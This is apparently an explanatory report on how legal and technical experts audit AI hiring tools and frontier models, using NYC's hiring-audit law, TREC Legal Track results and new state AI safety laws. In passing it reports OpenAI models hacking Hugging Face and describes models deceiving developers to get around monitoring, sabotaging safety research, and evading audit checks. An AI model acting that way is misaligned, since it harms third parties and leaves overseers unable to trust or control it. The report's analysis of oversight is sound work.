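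Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for investigations after a breach, which would apply whether or not a lawyer was involved. In exchange, companies would have to disclose specified technical evidence. The privilege would not cover routine checks before a breach. An AI audit contract could similarly separate evidence from advice. The evaluator would write a technical report that the employer has agreed to disclose, and the lawyer would write a confidential memo on the legal risk. The Premera court suggested that a lawyer's own document could be privileged if it drew on the audits to prepare for litigation, even though the audits were not. This division would protect the lawyer's advice, but it would not let the employer keep a bad ratio secret, which may be what it wants most.

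### When publishing looks riskier than silence

New York City's law requires covered employers to publish a summary of their audit, but an employer can still decide not to post one. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, gives 14 reports and 12 notices in its summary, *New Research*, because it counts only the 267 employers with openings in the city.

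Wright and colleagues do not treat the other employers as lawbreakers, because the law may not apply to them or the students may have missed their reports. They call this uncertainty "null compliance". When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

Wright and colleagues also offer a reason why some employers might not post their audits. They put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. The law does not protect employers from having a posted audit used against them in court. A company's lawyers might therefore conclude that breaking the posting rule is less risky than publishing evidence of a disparity.

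Some evidence supports this suggestion. One employer had removed its report before the study began, and an archived copy showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions, so its reason is unknown. It may have stopped using the software in New York. In related interviews by Groves and colleagues, several audit providers said that clients had paid for audits of software covered by the law and then declined to post them.

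The published ratios are weaker evidence. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the 13 distinct reports were below 0.8, which Wright and colleagues consider consistent with employers withholding bad results. But those nine could have come from anywhere between one and nine reports, so the low share does not conflict with the later finding by Gerchick and colleagues that about half of the posted audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The sample also consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and other employers may behave differently.

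Federal agencies have largely given up on disparate-impact claims since 2023, so an employer that publishes a low ratio now has more to fear from private lawsuits and state officials than from federal agencies. Not publishing an audit may also become riskier if New York City's new enforcement staff start to look for missing audits.

### What outsiders can judge from the documents

Even a published result may not help its readers. The Cornell students often failed to find an audit report after clicking through an average of 19 pages, and fewer than a third of the documents they flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. Wright and colleagues concluded that none of the reports explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply.

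People with more expertise have trouble too. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people between July and October 2023 about the documents that technology companies publish on their AI systems. Thirteen worked in civil society organisations and six in law or regulation. Each chose a type of document, such as Google's Model Cards or Meta's System Cards, and commented aloud while reading a real example.

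Participants valued such documents but often could not judge from them whether a system would harm anyone. A Model Card for face recognition gave the model's accuracy, but community groups wanted to know who would use it and for what. One researcher said, "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." Another participant, reading Meta's document on how Instagram ranks posts, found only a few examples of the ranking rules and wondered whether the company had picked the least controversial ones.

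Several participants wanted to know about decisions that the documents presented as purely technical, including who had defined the problem and why the company thought it needed an AI system. In a hiring audit, the equivalent would be a note on who chose the 0.8 threshold or decided to leave out incomplete applications. Participants also suspected that companies publish documents mainly for their best models. One researcher thought companies' lawyers discourage disclosing risks, because admitting knowledge of a harm could make the company liable for it.

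The study examines what these readers thought, not whether they would have judged the systems correctly with better documents. Most participants were from the United States. Some people refused to take part because a technology company was funding the research, so Kawakami and colleagues suspect that their sample was more sympathetic to the industry than average, which would make the participants' criticism stronger evidence.

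Some participants objected to the lists of limitations themselves. One lawyer read a Microsoft document about software that detects emotion in text and thought the limitations were too serious to justify selling the product, even if they were listed. Others thought such lists shift responsibility to the user. A hiring audit could have the same effect if the vendor treats "not tested on nursing jobs" as a warning to the employer, and the employer treats it as a technical footnote. The audit report would be more useful if it named the person who must arrange that test before anyone uses the software to screen nurses.

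## Checking the work at each handoff

A limitation such as "not tested on nursing jobs" can disappear at any step between the evaluator's notes and the employer's decision. Six checks could catch such losses while the team can still rerun the test or change the question. Much of the evidence for these checks comes from lawsuits and software licensing rather than audits, and it is stronger on how misunderstandings arise than on whether a particular check prevents them.

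### Writing down who decided what

The legal assessor opens a handoff record when choosing the rule, and both experts add to it until the lead auditor signs. The record gives each interpretation and the person who made it. For an invented résumé screener, a finished record might look like this:

| | Entry | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Title VII, disparate impact by sex, first step only (unequal effect) | Legal assessor |
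| Interpretation | "Selected" means that a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview, whatever the software recommended | Legal assessor |
| Population | Everyone who submitted a complete application for a warehouse supervisor job in 2025: 400 men and 300 women | Legal assessor; evaluator did the count |
| Metric | Women's interview rate divided by men's: 26% ÷ 30% = 0.87 | Evaluator |
| Pass criterion | A ratio of at least 0.8 and a gap of at most two standard errors | Legal assessor, before anyone calculated a rate |
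| Uncertainty | The gap is 1.2 standard errors; the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.68 to 1.10 | Evaluator |
| Exclusions | 30 more applicants who did not state their sex, 8 of whom got interviews | Evaluator proposed, legal assessor agreed |
| Expiry | December 31, 2026, or earlier if the vendor updates the model or the employer changes the cut-off score | Both |
| Sign-off | April 14, 2026, after both experts had confirmed every row | Lead auditor |

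Suppose the evaluator's first draft had defined the metric as the share of applicants whom the software marked "advance". The software marked 200 of the men and 141 of the women, for a ratio of 0.94. A legal assessor reading the draft would see that the interpretation row refers to interviews but the metric row refers to recommendations. A memo that gave only "impact ratio: 0.94" would not reveal the mismatch.

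Now suppose the online form asks whether applicants can work nights and rejects anyone who answers no, before the software reads the résumé. The vendor's data leave these people out. If the question turned away 50 men and 100 women, the true interview rates are 120 of 450 men and 78 of 400 women, so the women's rate is 0.73 times the men's. The legal assessor might want to test the question as a separate hiring practice, but first has to know it exists. Every row of the record still looks correct to both experts, because they believe the data include every complete application.

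Lawyers who advise on software licences depend on engineers' records in a similar way. In *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer*, Wintersgill, Stalnaker and colleagues (2024) surveyed 30 US lawyers and compliance experts about open source software and interviewed 16 of them. Open source software is code that others may reuse under a licence, and some licences oblige a company that builds on the code to publish its own code too. Of the 30, 24 said they needed to know where each component came from. One lawyer said that developers often remember that a component was open source but not which licence applied when they copied it, and the web page may have changed since.

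A compliance expert disagreed, claiming they could tell "what's in your products within minutes". Wintersgill and colleagues suggest that the two may have had different tasks in mind, because finding one violation is easier than listing every component. Reconstructing an audit is more like listing every component, because any undocumented choice might have changed the result.

Someone also has to read the records. One manager described developers who carefully documented that they had copied code from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum the company had told them not to use. New York City's regulator had a workbook for reviewing hiring audits but did not use it. Wintersgill and colleagues did not measure whether companies with better records had fewer violations.

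### Deciding borderline cases before the test

Before the evaluator runs the test, the legal assessor should decide how to treat some difficult cases, such as an applicant who withdrew after getting an interview or one who applied twice. The evaluator can take such cases from the employer's data, but that would not uncover the night-shift question, because the people it rejected are missing from the data. The team should therefore also go through the application form and invent a case for each way an application can end.

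The Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) produced figures on how much it helps to consult a lawyer in advance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted these exercises from 2006 to 2011 to test systems that search for evidence. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large organisation may have millions to search. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) traces the idea for the exercises to Jason Baron, a lawyer at the National Archives. In a tobacco case, 25 archivists and lawyers had spent six months reviewing about 200,000 White House emails, which left no time to sample the other 19.8 million.

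*Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008) describes an exercise in which one lawyer had the final say on what counted as relevant to each request. Each team could consult that lawyer for up to ten hours, by phone or email or by sending sample documents. The team then had to classify nearly seven million documents from tobacco lawsuits as relevant or not. The requests were vague, as real ones often are. One covered payments to foreign officials but did not specify whether lawful payments counted. Another covered retail marketing "campaigns" for cigarettes without defining the term.

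The organisers measured recall, the share of all relevant documents that a team found, and precision, the share of the team's chosen documents that were relevant. They combined the two in a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the marketing request, the search company H5 spent 485 minutes with the lawyer and scored 0.705. The other three teams spent between 5 and 105 minutes and scored between 0.05 and 0.26. The University of Pittsburgh's team, which used five minutes, was about as precise as H5 (0.80 against 0.81), but it found less than 3% of the relevant documents, while H5 found 62%. Oard and colleagues left open whether Pittsburgh understood the request too narrowly or used a search method that missed too much.

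Across all three requests that year, time with the lawyer and F1 had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But that figure is based on only seven entries, and only H5's had more than 105 minutes. The organisers also pooled the results of searches whose designers had never spoken to the lawyer. On the marketing request, this pool scored 0.39, better than three of the four teams that had consulted the lawyer.

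The relationship was weaker the following year. In *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues (2009) report on 24 entries from 11 teams, which searched the emails of the energy company Enron. Without one request that had unreliable scores, the correlation was 0.424 (95% confidence interval −0.022 to 0.730), so there may have been no relationship. Six entries scored at least 0.7, and five of these used less than half the time allowed. The University of Waterloo produced four of those five.

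Teams chose how much time to spend with the lawyer, so neither year's figures show that the time improved their results. More careful teams may have asked more questions, and they might have searched better even without the lawyer's help.

The lawyers thought the quality of the conversations mattered more than the quantity. Many were still surprised by how little contact most teams had with them, according to reflections published by the TREC Legal Track. Delgado and colleagues recount that the lawyers complained that some teams did not know what to ask. The lawyers advised teams to explore the documents early and ask about specific examples, while there was still time to change course. This advice supports settling borderline cases before an audit's test, though it rests on experience rather than a measured effect. Hedin and colleagues left open whether sample documents worked better than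 phone calls or emailed questions.

Search technology has improved a great deal since 2009, but somebody still has to decide whether a lawful payment counts.

### Restating each other's work

Once they have a draft specification, the two experts can explain each other's part. The evaluator describes what the rule requires, the legal assessor describes what the test will count, and each corrects the other. They should also work through an example, because it is easy to repeat a definition without understanding it. The legal assessor could calculate the ratio by hand for ten invented applicants, including one who applied twice and one who did not state their sex. If the answer differs from the program's, one of the experts has misunderstood something.

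A lawyer in the licensing study described a very senior developer who explained to the legal team how various licences worked. Parts of the explanation were true, but others contradicted the licences. The lawyer thought experienced engineers sometimes see themselves as "quasi-lawyers", partly because many know more about open source software than the lawyers they deal with. The legal team could correct this developer because he or she had explained the licences aloud. An equally confident developer who said nothing would have applied the mistake.

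Engineers and lawyers can distrust each other. Another lawyer said that training has to convince engineers that the compliance work is reasonable and possible, and convince lawyers that it will substantially reduce the risk. Wintersgill and colleagues heard from lawyers and compliance staff, so developers might describe the same disagreements differently.

Some technology companies use similar exercises to discuss fairness. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, including data scientists, designers and product managers. Data scientists often judged a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers thought about the harm that users might notice. One data scientist worked with user researchers on a glossary that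 explained mathematical definitions of fairness with healthcare scenarios. A designer ran meetings in which colleagues compared how they evaluated fairness, and drew the connections between their methods as they talked. The designer said that the colleagues afterwards "finally understood each other's goals" and began to use similar terms.

These are the participants' own accounts, and Deng and colleagues did not test whether the meetings prevented mistakes. They also list no lawyers among the participants.

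### Bringing the legal assessor into the test

The legal assessor can find some errors without reading any code. In the résumé audit, the assessor could submit a few test applications through the employer's form, including one from a person who can't work nights, and then look for them in the vendor's data. That person's application would be missing, which would reveal the problem that the handoff record did not. Among the teams that built bankruptcy software, the one successful pair that included a law student had worked closely together on the program, but a single pair is weak evidence.

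The Legal Track is more evidence that a lawyer who looks at individual results can find mistakes. To score the teams in 2008, volunteers, mostly law students, first judged a sample of documents using the senior lawyers' guidelines. Teams could appeal judgements that contradicted the guidance they had received, and the senior lawyers agreed with 762 of the 966 appeals. On the marketing request, these corrections raised H5's score by 0.277, from about 0.43.

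The volunteers' overall error rate was probably much lower than those appeals suggest, because teams appealed only judgements they thought were wrong. The process also depended on teams choosing to appeal. On one request in 2009, one team made no appeals and the other made few, and Hedin and colleagues concluded that the scores for that request were unreliable. An audit team has the same problem if the legal assessor sees only the cases that the evaluator finds doubtful. The assessor should also examine a random sample of the cases that the evaluator finds straightforward.

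The timing of legal review also matters. In the licensing study, 18 of the 30 respondents had seen improper use of licensed software delay the development or release of a company's product. Eight of them said engineers had to rework the software as a result. One compliance expert said that companies often leave the legal review until the end, when they have a "jumble of code" and problems are hard to fix. Several respondents preferred regular reviews during development, and one lawyer recommended a final check as well, in case somebody had added a component without reporting it.

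An audit team could similarly run the test on a small batch of applications before using the full data. The legal assessor would check how the program classified each application. Nobody would calculate selection rates for men and women yet, just as nobody does when the team sets the pass criterion.

### Repeating part of the work

Two competent people can apply the same instructions differently. In 2008, the Legal Track's organisers gave new reviewers up to 20 previously judged documents for each of 12 requests. According to Oard and colleagues, the new reviewers confirmed 58% of the earlier "relevant" judgements and reversed 18% of the "not relevant" ones. Search teams differed even more. On one request in 2009, four teams together selected 6,063 emails, and all four agreed on only 101 of them. Some of that disagreement came from their search methods rather than from how they read the request.

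Comparing reviewers can also expose a basic misunderstanding. In 2009, one reviewer marked 64% of a batch of documents as relevant, while the average for the other batches was 9%. The organisers had assigned emails to batches at random, so the documents could not plausibly explain the gap. Hedin and colleagues suspect that the reviewer was looking for documents relevant to any of the seven requests instead of the assigned one. They discarded the whole batch. The teams' appeals had revealed the problem, so it might have gone unnoticed on a request where nobody appealed.

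The organisers planned a more systematic check for the following year. According to *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010), about 10% of the documents in each batch would also go to a second reviewer. The senior lawyer would judge a sample of the first reviewers' decisions so that the organisers could estimate how far each reviewer's judgements differed from the lawyer's. Appeals would help determine the sample, but the lawyer would no longer have to examine every one.

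In the résumé audit, a second evaluator could reclassify a random 70 of the 700 applicants. If the first evaluator had misclassified 35 applicants, the sample would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. If there were only three mistakes, the chance would fall to about 27%. Repeating a tenth of the work would therefore usually catch a systematic error but miss a rare one.

The second evaluator should get the data directly from the vendor and ask how the vendor produced them. Rechecking the first evaluator's file would not reveal the people whom the night-shift question turned away, because they are missing from it. Likewise, a second legal assessor should read the rule before seeing the first assessor's interpretation, or both may accept the same mistake. Repeating the work this way is expensive, so a small employer may be able to afford it only for the one or two choices that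 could change the result.

### Naming the person who makes the final judgement

If the second team disagrees with the first, somebody has to decide between them. The Legal Track gave that power to one lawyer for each request. Oard and colleagues explain that in a real lawsuit, a search team has to apply the view of relevance held by the senior lawyer who is responsible for the search, and does not have to weigh every other possible view.

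Having one person decide gives everyone the same standard, but that person can also make the same mistake throughout. The organisers scored the teams on how well they matched the lawyer's view, so the scores did not measure whether that view was right. Delgado and colleagues also note that the lawyers had established professional rules about searching for evidence. The person responsible for an AI audit's conclusion often has less guidance and should record why they chose one interpretation over another.

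People in the licensing study differed on who was responsible for compliance. The director of one company's open source office thought it was ultimately up to the developers, because they worked most closely with the code. An in-house lawyer said training was meant to help engineers understand the review process, not to have them make legal decisions. Either arrangement can work if developers and lawyers know which one applies.

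In an audit, the evaluator could be responsible for the figures, the legal assessor for the interpretation, and the lead auditor for the conclusion. Neither the Legal Track nor the licensing study compared teams with and without a named owner, so they cannot show how many errors naming one would prevent.

### Who does the extra work

Someone has to prepare the examples, arrange the meetings and keep the record up to date. In Deng and colleagues' study, this work often fell to a few people who cared about fairness, whatever their official job. An engineer at a small consultancy used spare time to write an introduction to AI fairness for colleagues, and the company later gave it to all new employees. Keeping it current sometimes required several major revisions in a week.

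Most of the companies did not consider this work in annual performance reviews, and managers often failed to see how long it took. Colleagues sometimes treated it as a one-off task. When a designer scheduled another workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether they had already found the answer at the last one. A research scientist said engineers left meetings and let others turn the discussion into usable guidelines. Every participant had already worked on fairness, so the study may have missed companies where nobody did this work.

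Some practitioners got around the lack of support by adding fairness questions to an existing review. One data scientist's company had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist, so the data scientist's team added its questions to the privacy assessment that every product team had to complete before launching a feature. People from other teams then got in touch, wanting to work on fairness too. A product manager scored models from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those that nobody had analysed for fairness, because engineers "just don't like low scores".

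The participants had doubts about these tactics. Another product manager said that such numbers lost many nuances of fairness. The data scientist did not expect the arrangement with the privacy team to last and wanted senior managers to pay for separate fairness work.

An employer could add the handoff record to its privacy or purchasing review in the same way, so that someone would at least have to fill it in. But a privacy specialist who reads "everyone who submitted a complete application" may have no reason to ask about the night-shift question. The audit contract should therefore provide payment for the hours the evaluator and the legal assessor spend checking each other's work, and require the employer to name someone who can explain how applications enter the system.

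## Assessing frontier AI models against laws and company commitments

Developers of frontier models mostly follow rules they wrote themselves, whereas employers in New York City must follow hiring-audit rules that a city agency wrote. A developer's safety framework is its published commitments on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to comply with their frameworks. The developer therefore writes the standard it must meet, runs many of the tests and is the first to judge the results.

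### Who tests the models and who can overrule the developer

Developers also let some outsiders test their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviews these assessments as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few saw a model early or in more depth. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States had tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

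Developers take part in assessments voluntarily, usually under confidential contracts, and can influence their timing, scope and publication. An evaluator who thinks a model is unsafe can advise against releasing it, but the developer decides whether to do so. A state attorney general can later ask a court to find that the developer broke the law.

Three states have passed such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The laws concern "catastrophic risk", which broadly means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage.

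| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Developer must follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

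SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer's framework to cover ten subjects. These include how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. The act does not specify what the thresholds should be. It bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

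The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly identical, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The act gives private individuals no right to sue.

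Even lawyers can get these details wrong. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the law firm Skadden, puts New York's threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 people. The amended act sets it at 50, so the figure of 100 may come from an earlier version. An evaluator who relied on the summary would start with the wrong threshold.

### Governments that can check the claims

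Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They think California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

New York is only starting to build that capacity. Its new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17, about six weeks before the act takes effect (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). New York City's hiring law had already shown how much a regulator can miss when it doesn't consult technical experts.

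From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire a private, independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act and explain each deviation. Levi and colleagues report that the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. But whether a developer has substantially complied is at least partly a legal question, so an auditor with only technical expertise would need a lawyer's help. The developer must publish a redacted report and send it to the attorney general, who can disagree with the auditor and sue.

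Other governments may copy the idea. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license independent organisations to audit large developers. It also describes a Virginia law that requires a study of a similar system.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the act as adopted in 2024, these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Brundage and colleagues found that the code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems and information security. The California and New York acts only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and they leave out social harms such as emotional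 dependence on AI, which the code partly covers.

### A hack that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, according to Fortune (2026). SB 53, California's first AI safety law, did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026).

The act's definition of a "critical safety incident" may explain why. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An evaluator could therefore document every step of a break-in at another company, and a legal assessor could still correctly conclude that the act didn't require the developer to report it.

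OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen the law, although one expert told Fortune that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

### Verifying a claim and evaluating a practice

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to do both verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation means measuring or analysing a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and in an audit the evaluator also compares the result with a standard.

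Suppose a developer states that, before release, it tested whether the final version of a model would help with biological weapons. An auditor can verify this by comparing the version in the test logs with the version that customers use. But the claim could be true even if the test consisted of twenty easy questions. To evaluate the practice, the auditor must judge whether the test would have revealed a dangerous ability if the model had one.

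The auditor also needs a standard for deciding whether a test is good enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest using laws, industry practice and the company's own policies, but they acknowledge that there are no agreed criteria detailed enough for frontier audits yet. This could be a problem in Illinois, where the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

More than 40 people contributed to the paper, and several work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations could benefit if audits became common. Not every contributor endorses every claim in the paper.

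### Judging a company by one of its models

Most outside assessments measure what a model can do and, increasingly, how it tends to behave. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk, their safety culture or the controls around a model. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one component but draws the wrong conclusion about the company.

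An auditor who examines only a developer's best-known product can miss its other systems. These may include research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything the public can use.

A change in settings can also make a sound result misleading. OpenAI's system card (safety document) for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex says that users can choose which websites the software may visit for each project. An evaluator who tested the model without internet access would learn little about how it behaves when a user lets it visit any website.

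Safe parts can combine into an unsafe system. For example, a model might refuse to plan a cyberattack but help with each step in separate conversations. Conversely, strong controls can make a dangerous model fairly safe to use.

A company that protects its public product well can still have poor security for its internal systems. Someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) can run the model without the company's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

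Their remedy is to examine models, computing hardware and governance together. This makes it harder to write a clear pass criterion. Two evaluators can more easily agree on how often a model solved a hacking exercise than on whether a company has a good safety culture. An audit team could instead ask narrower questions about governance, such as whether anyone released a model before the required sign-off.

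### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit reports state one of four AI Assurance Levels, to show how much the auditor could check and how much the auditor took on trust:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Staff may not follow the documents; the company may have undisclosed systems |
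| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, decision records and staff | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

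After three weeks of testing, a level 1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor could add that the company's own test results were reproducible and that the company followed its release procedure. The "substantially complied" verdict in Illinois seems to require at least level 2, because an auditor who relies mostly on the company's statements can't tell whether the company follows its framework.

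The levels describe how strong the evidence is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude at level 3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible. A buyer who sees "level 3" in an advertisement might easily mistake it for a safety rating.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 technically infeasible, but thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

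### A lead auditor and a consortium

Few organisations have all the expertise such an audit needs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialist firms form a consortium, or that a lead auditor hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the conclusion. If a separate firm tests the company's information security, the lead auditor must see its findings. Otherwise each firm may assume the other has checked for AI-specific attacks, such as tampering with training data.

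The proposal's minimum list of expertise is AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. It names law firms as possible providers but doesn't list law as a separate requirement. That is a weakness, because someone has to interpret the regulations and written policies that companies are checked against.

Experts with no ties to the developers are also hard to find. Many own shares in frontier companies, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require everyone else to disclose theirs. Experts also move to jobs with developers quickly. Dean Ball, one of the paper's contributors, has since joined OpenAI, and one of Ziosi's co-writers is now at Anthropic.

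Financial auditors often consider an audit firm's independence threatened once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A firm with only five or six possible clients may be unable to stay below that limit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want alternatives to developers choosing and paying their own auditors.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but applied its strongest cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution.

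The framework also calls for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI answered that the framework did not require them for this model.

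| | Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the framework requires the safeguards | When a model has a high cybersecurity rating | When a model has a high cybersecurity rating and can also work independently over long periods |
| Whether the model's independence matters | No | Yes |
| Conclusion | OpenAI broke its commitment | OpenAI kept its commitment |

OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. In the system card, it said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

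The two sides disagree about what the framework means, and better testing could not settle that. Testing matters only under OpenAI's reading, and OpenAI's evidence was indirect. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project doubted the result because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

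OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently for the two risks. It applied the high rating for cyber capability without definitive evidence that the capability was dangerous, but concluded that the model was below the autonomy threshold without a definitive test. OpenAI could reply that its substitute tests and its experts both supported the conclusion on autonomy. But the framework's readers need to know how much evidence the company requires before it treats a model as dangerous.

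A legal assessor would also have to interpret SB 53, whose good-faith exception covers statements about compliance but, as written, not the separate duty to comply. A developer that sincerely misread its own framework could therefore still breach that duty. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. OpenAI described its explanation in the system card as a clarification, but a critic could say the company changed the criterion when it became inconvenient.

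In February 2026, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 demands little, since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

An audit contract could have limited this dispute to the evidence by having someone outside the product team decide, before the tests, whether one condition or two triggered the safeguards and which autonomy score counted as high. An auditor could then have checked whether OpenAI followed its procedure and whether the tests measured autonomy well.

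### 28 successes with the model and 20 without

Even a clearly worded criterion can leave the verdict open if it doesn't specify who has to prove what. Imagine a trial of whether a model helps untrained people make a biological weapon, in which 100 volunteers attempt a harmless substitute for one step. Fifty can use only the internet, and 20 of them succeed. The other 50 can also use the model, and 28 succeed.

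The success rates are 40% and 56%, so the estimated gain, often called uplift, is 16 percentage points. The evaluator calculates its standard error and 95% confidence interval:

standard error = √(0.40 × 0.60/50 + 0.56 × 0.44/50) ≈ 0.099

interval = 0.16 ± 1.96 × 0.099, or about −3 to 35 points

The evaluator can truthfully report "no significant uplift", because the interval includes zero. A critic can just as truthfully reply that the trial cannot rule out a large uplift. Suppose the developer considers a gain of 10 points dangerous. The verdict then depends on how the framework uses that number:

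| The framework requires extra safeguards | Result of this trial |
|---|---|
| if the trial shows that the model helps (the whole interval is above zero) | No safeguards |
| if the estimated gain is at least 10 points | Safeguards |
| unless the trial shows that the gain is below 10 points (the whole interval is below 10) | Safeguards |

Both rules lead to mistakes. If the model's true uplift is 16 points, a trial of this size has only about a 37% chance of showing that the model helps, so a developer that waits for such proof before adding extra safeguards will usually release the dangerous model without them. If the model gives no help at all, the same trial has only about a 17% chance of showing that the gain is below 10 points, so a developer that has to prove safety will usually add safeguards to a harmless model.

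A larger trial reduces both problems. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 26 points, and all three rules would require safeguards. The developer would need about 380 people in each group to give a harmless model an 80% chance of passing the strictest rule. Recruiting them might be slow and expensive, and a developer without the burden of proof has little reason to pay for it.

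The evaluator can calculate these error rates, but someone else has to decide which mistake is worse. A missed danger could contribute to many deaths, which favours requiring the developer to prove safety. The argument for the opposite rule is that unnecessary safeguards may block legitimate research, and that for some risks no affordable trial could prove safety. If the framework does not settle this, the developer will probably decide under pressure to release the model.

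The legal assessor should also review the published wording. A transparency report that states "no significant uplift" but omits the interval could mislead readers, even if every word is accurate. Whether it would be materially misleading under SB 53 is uncertain. The developer can avoid the risk by publishing the interval.

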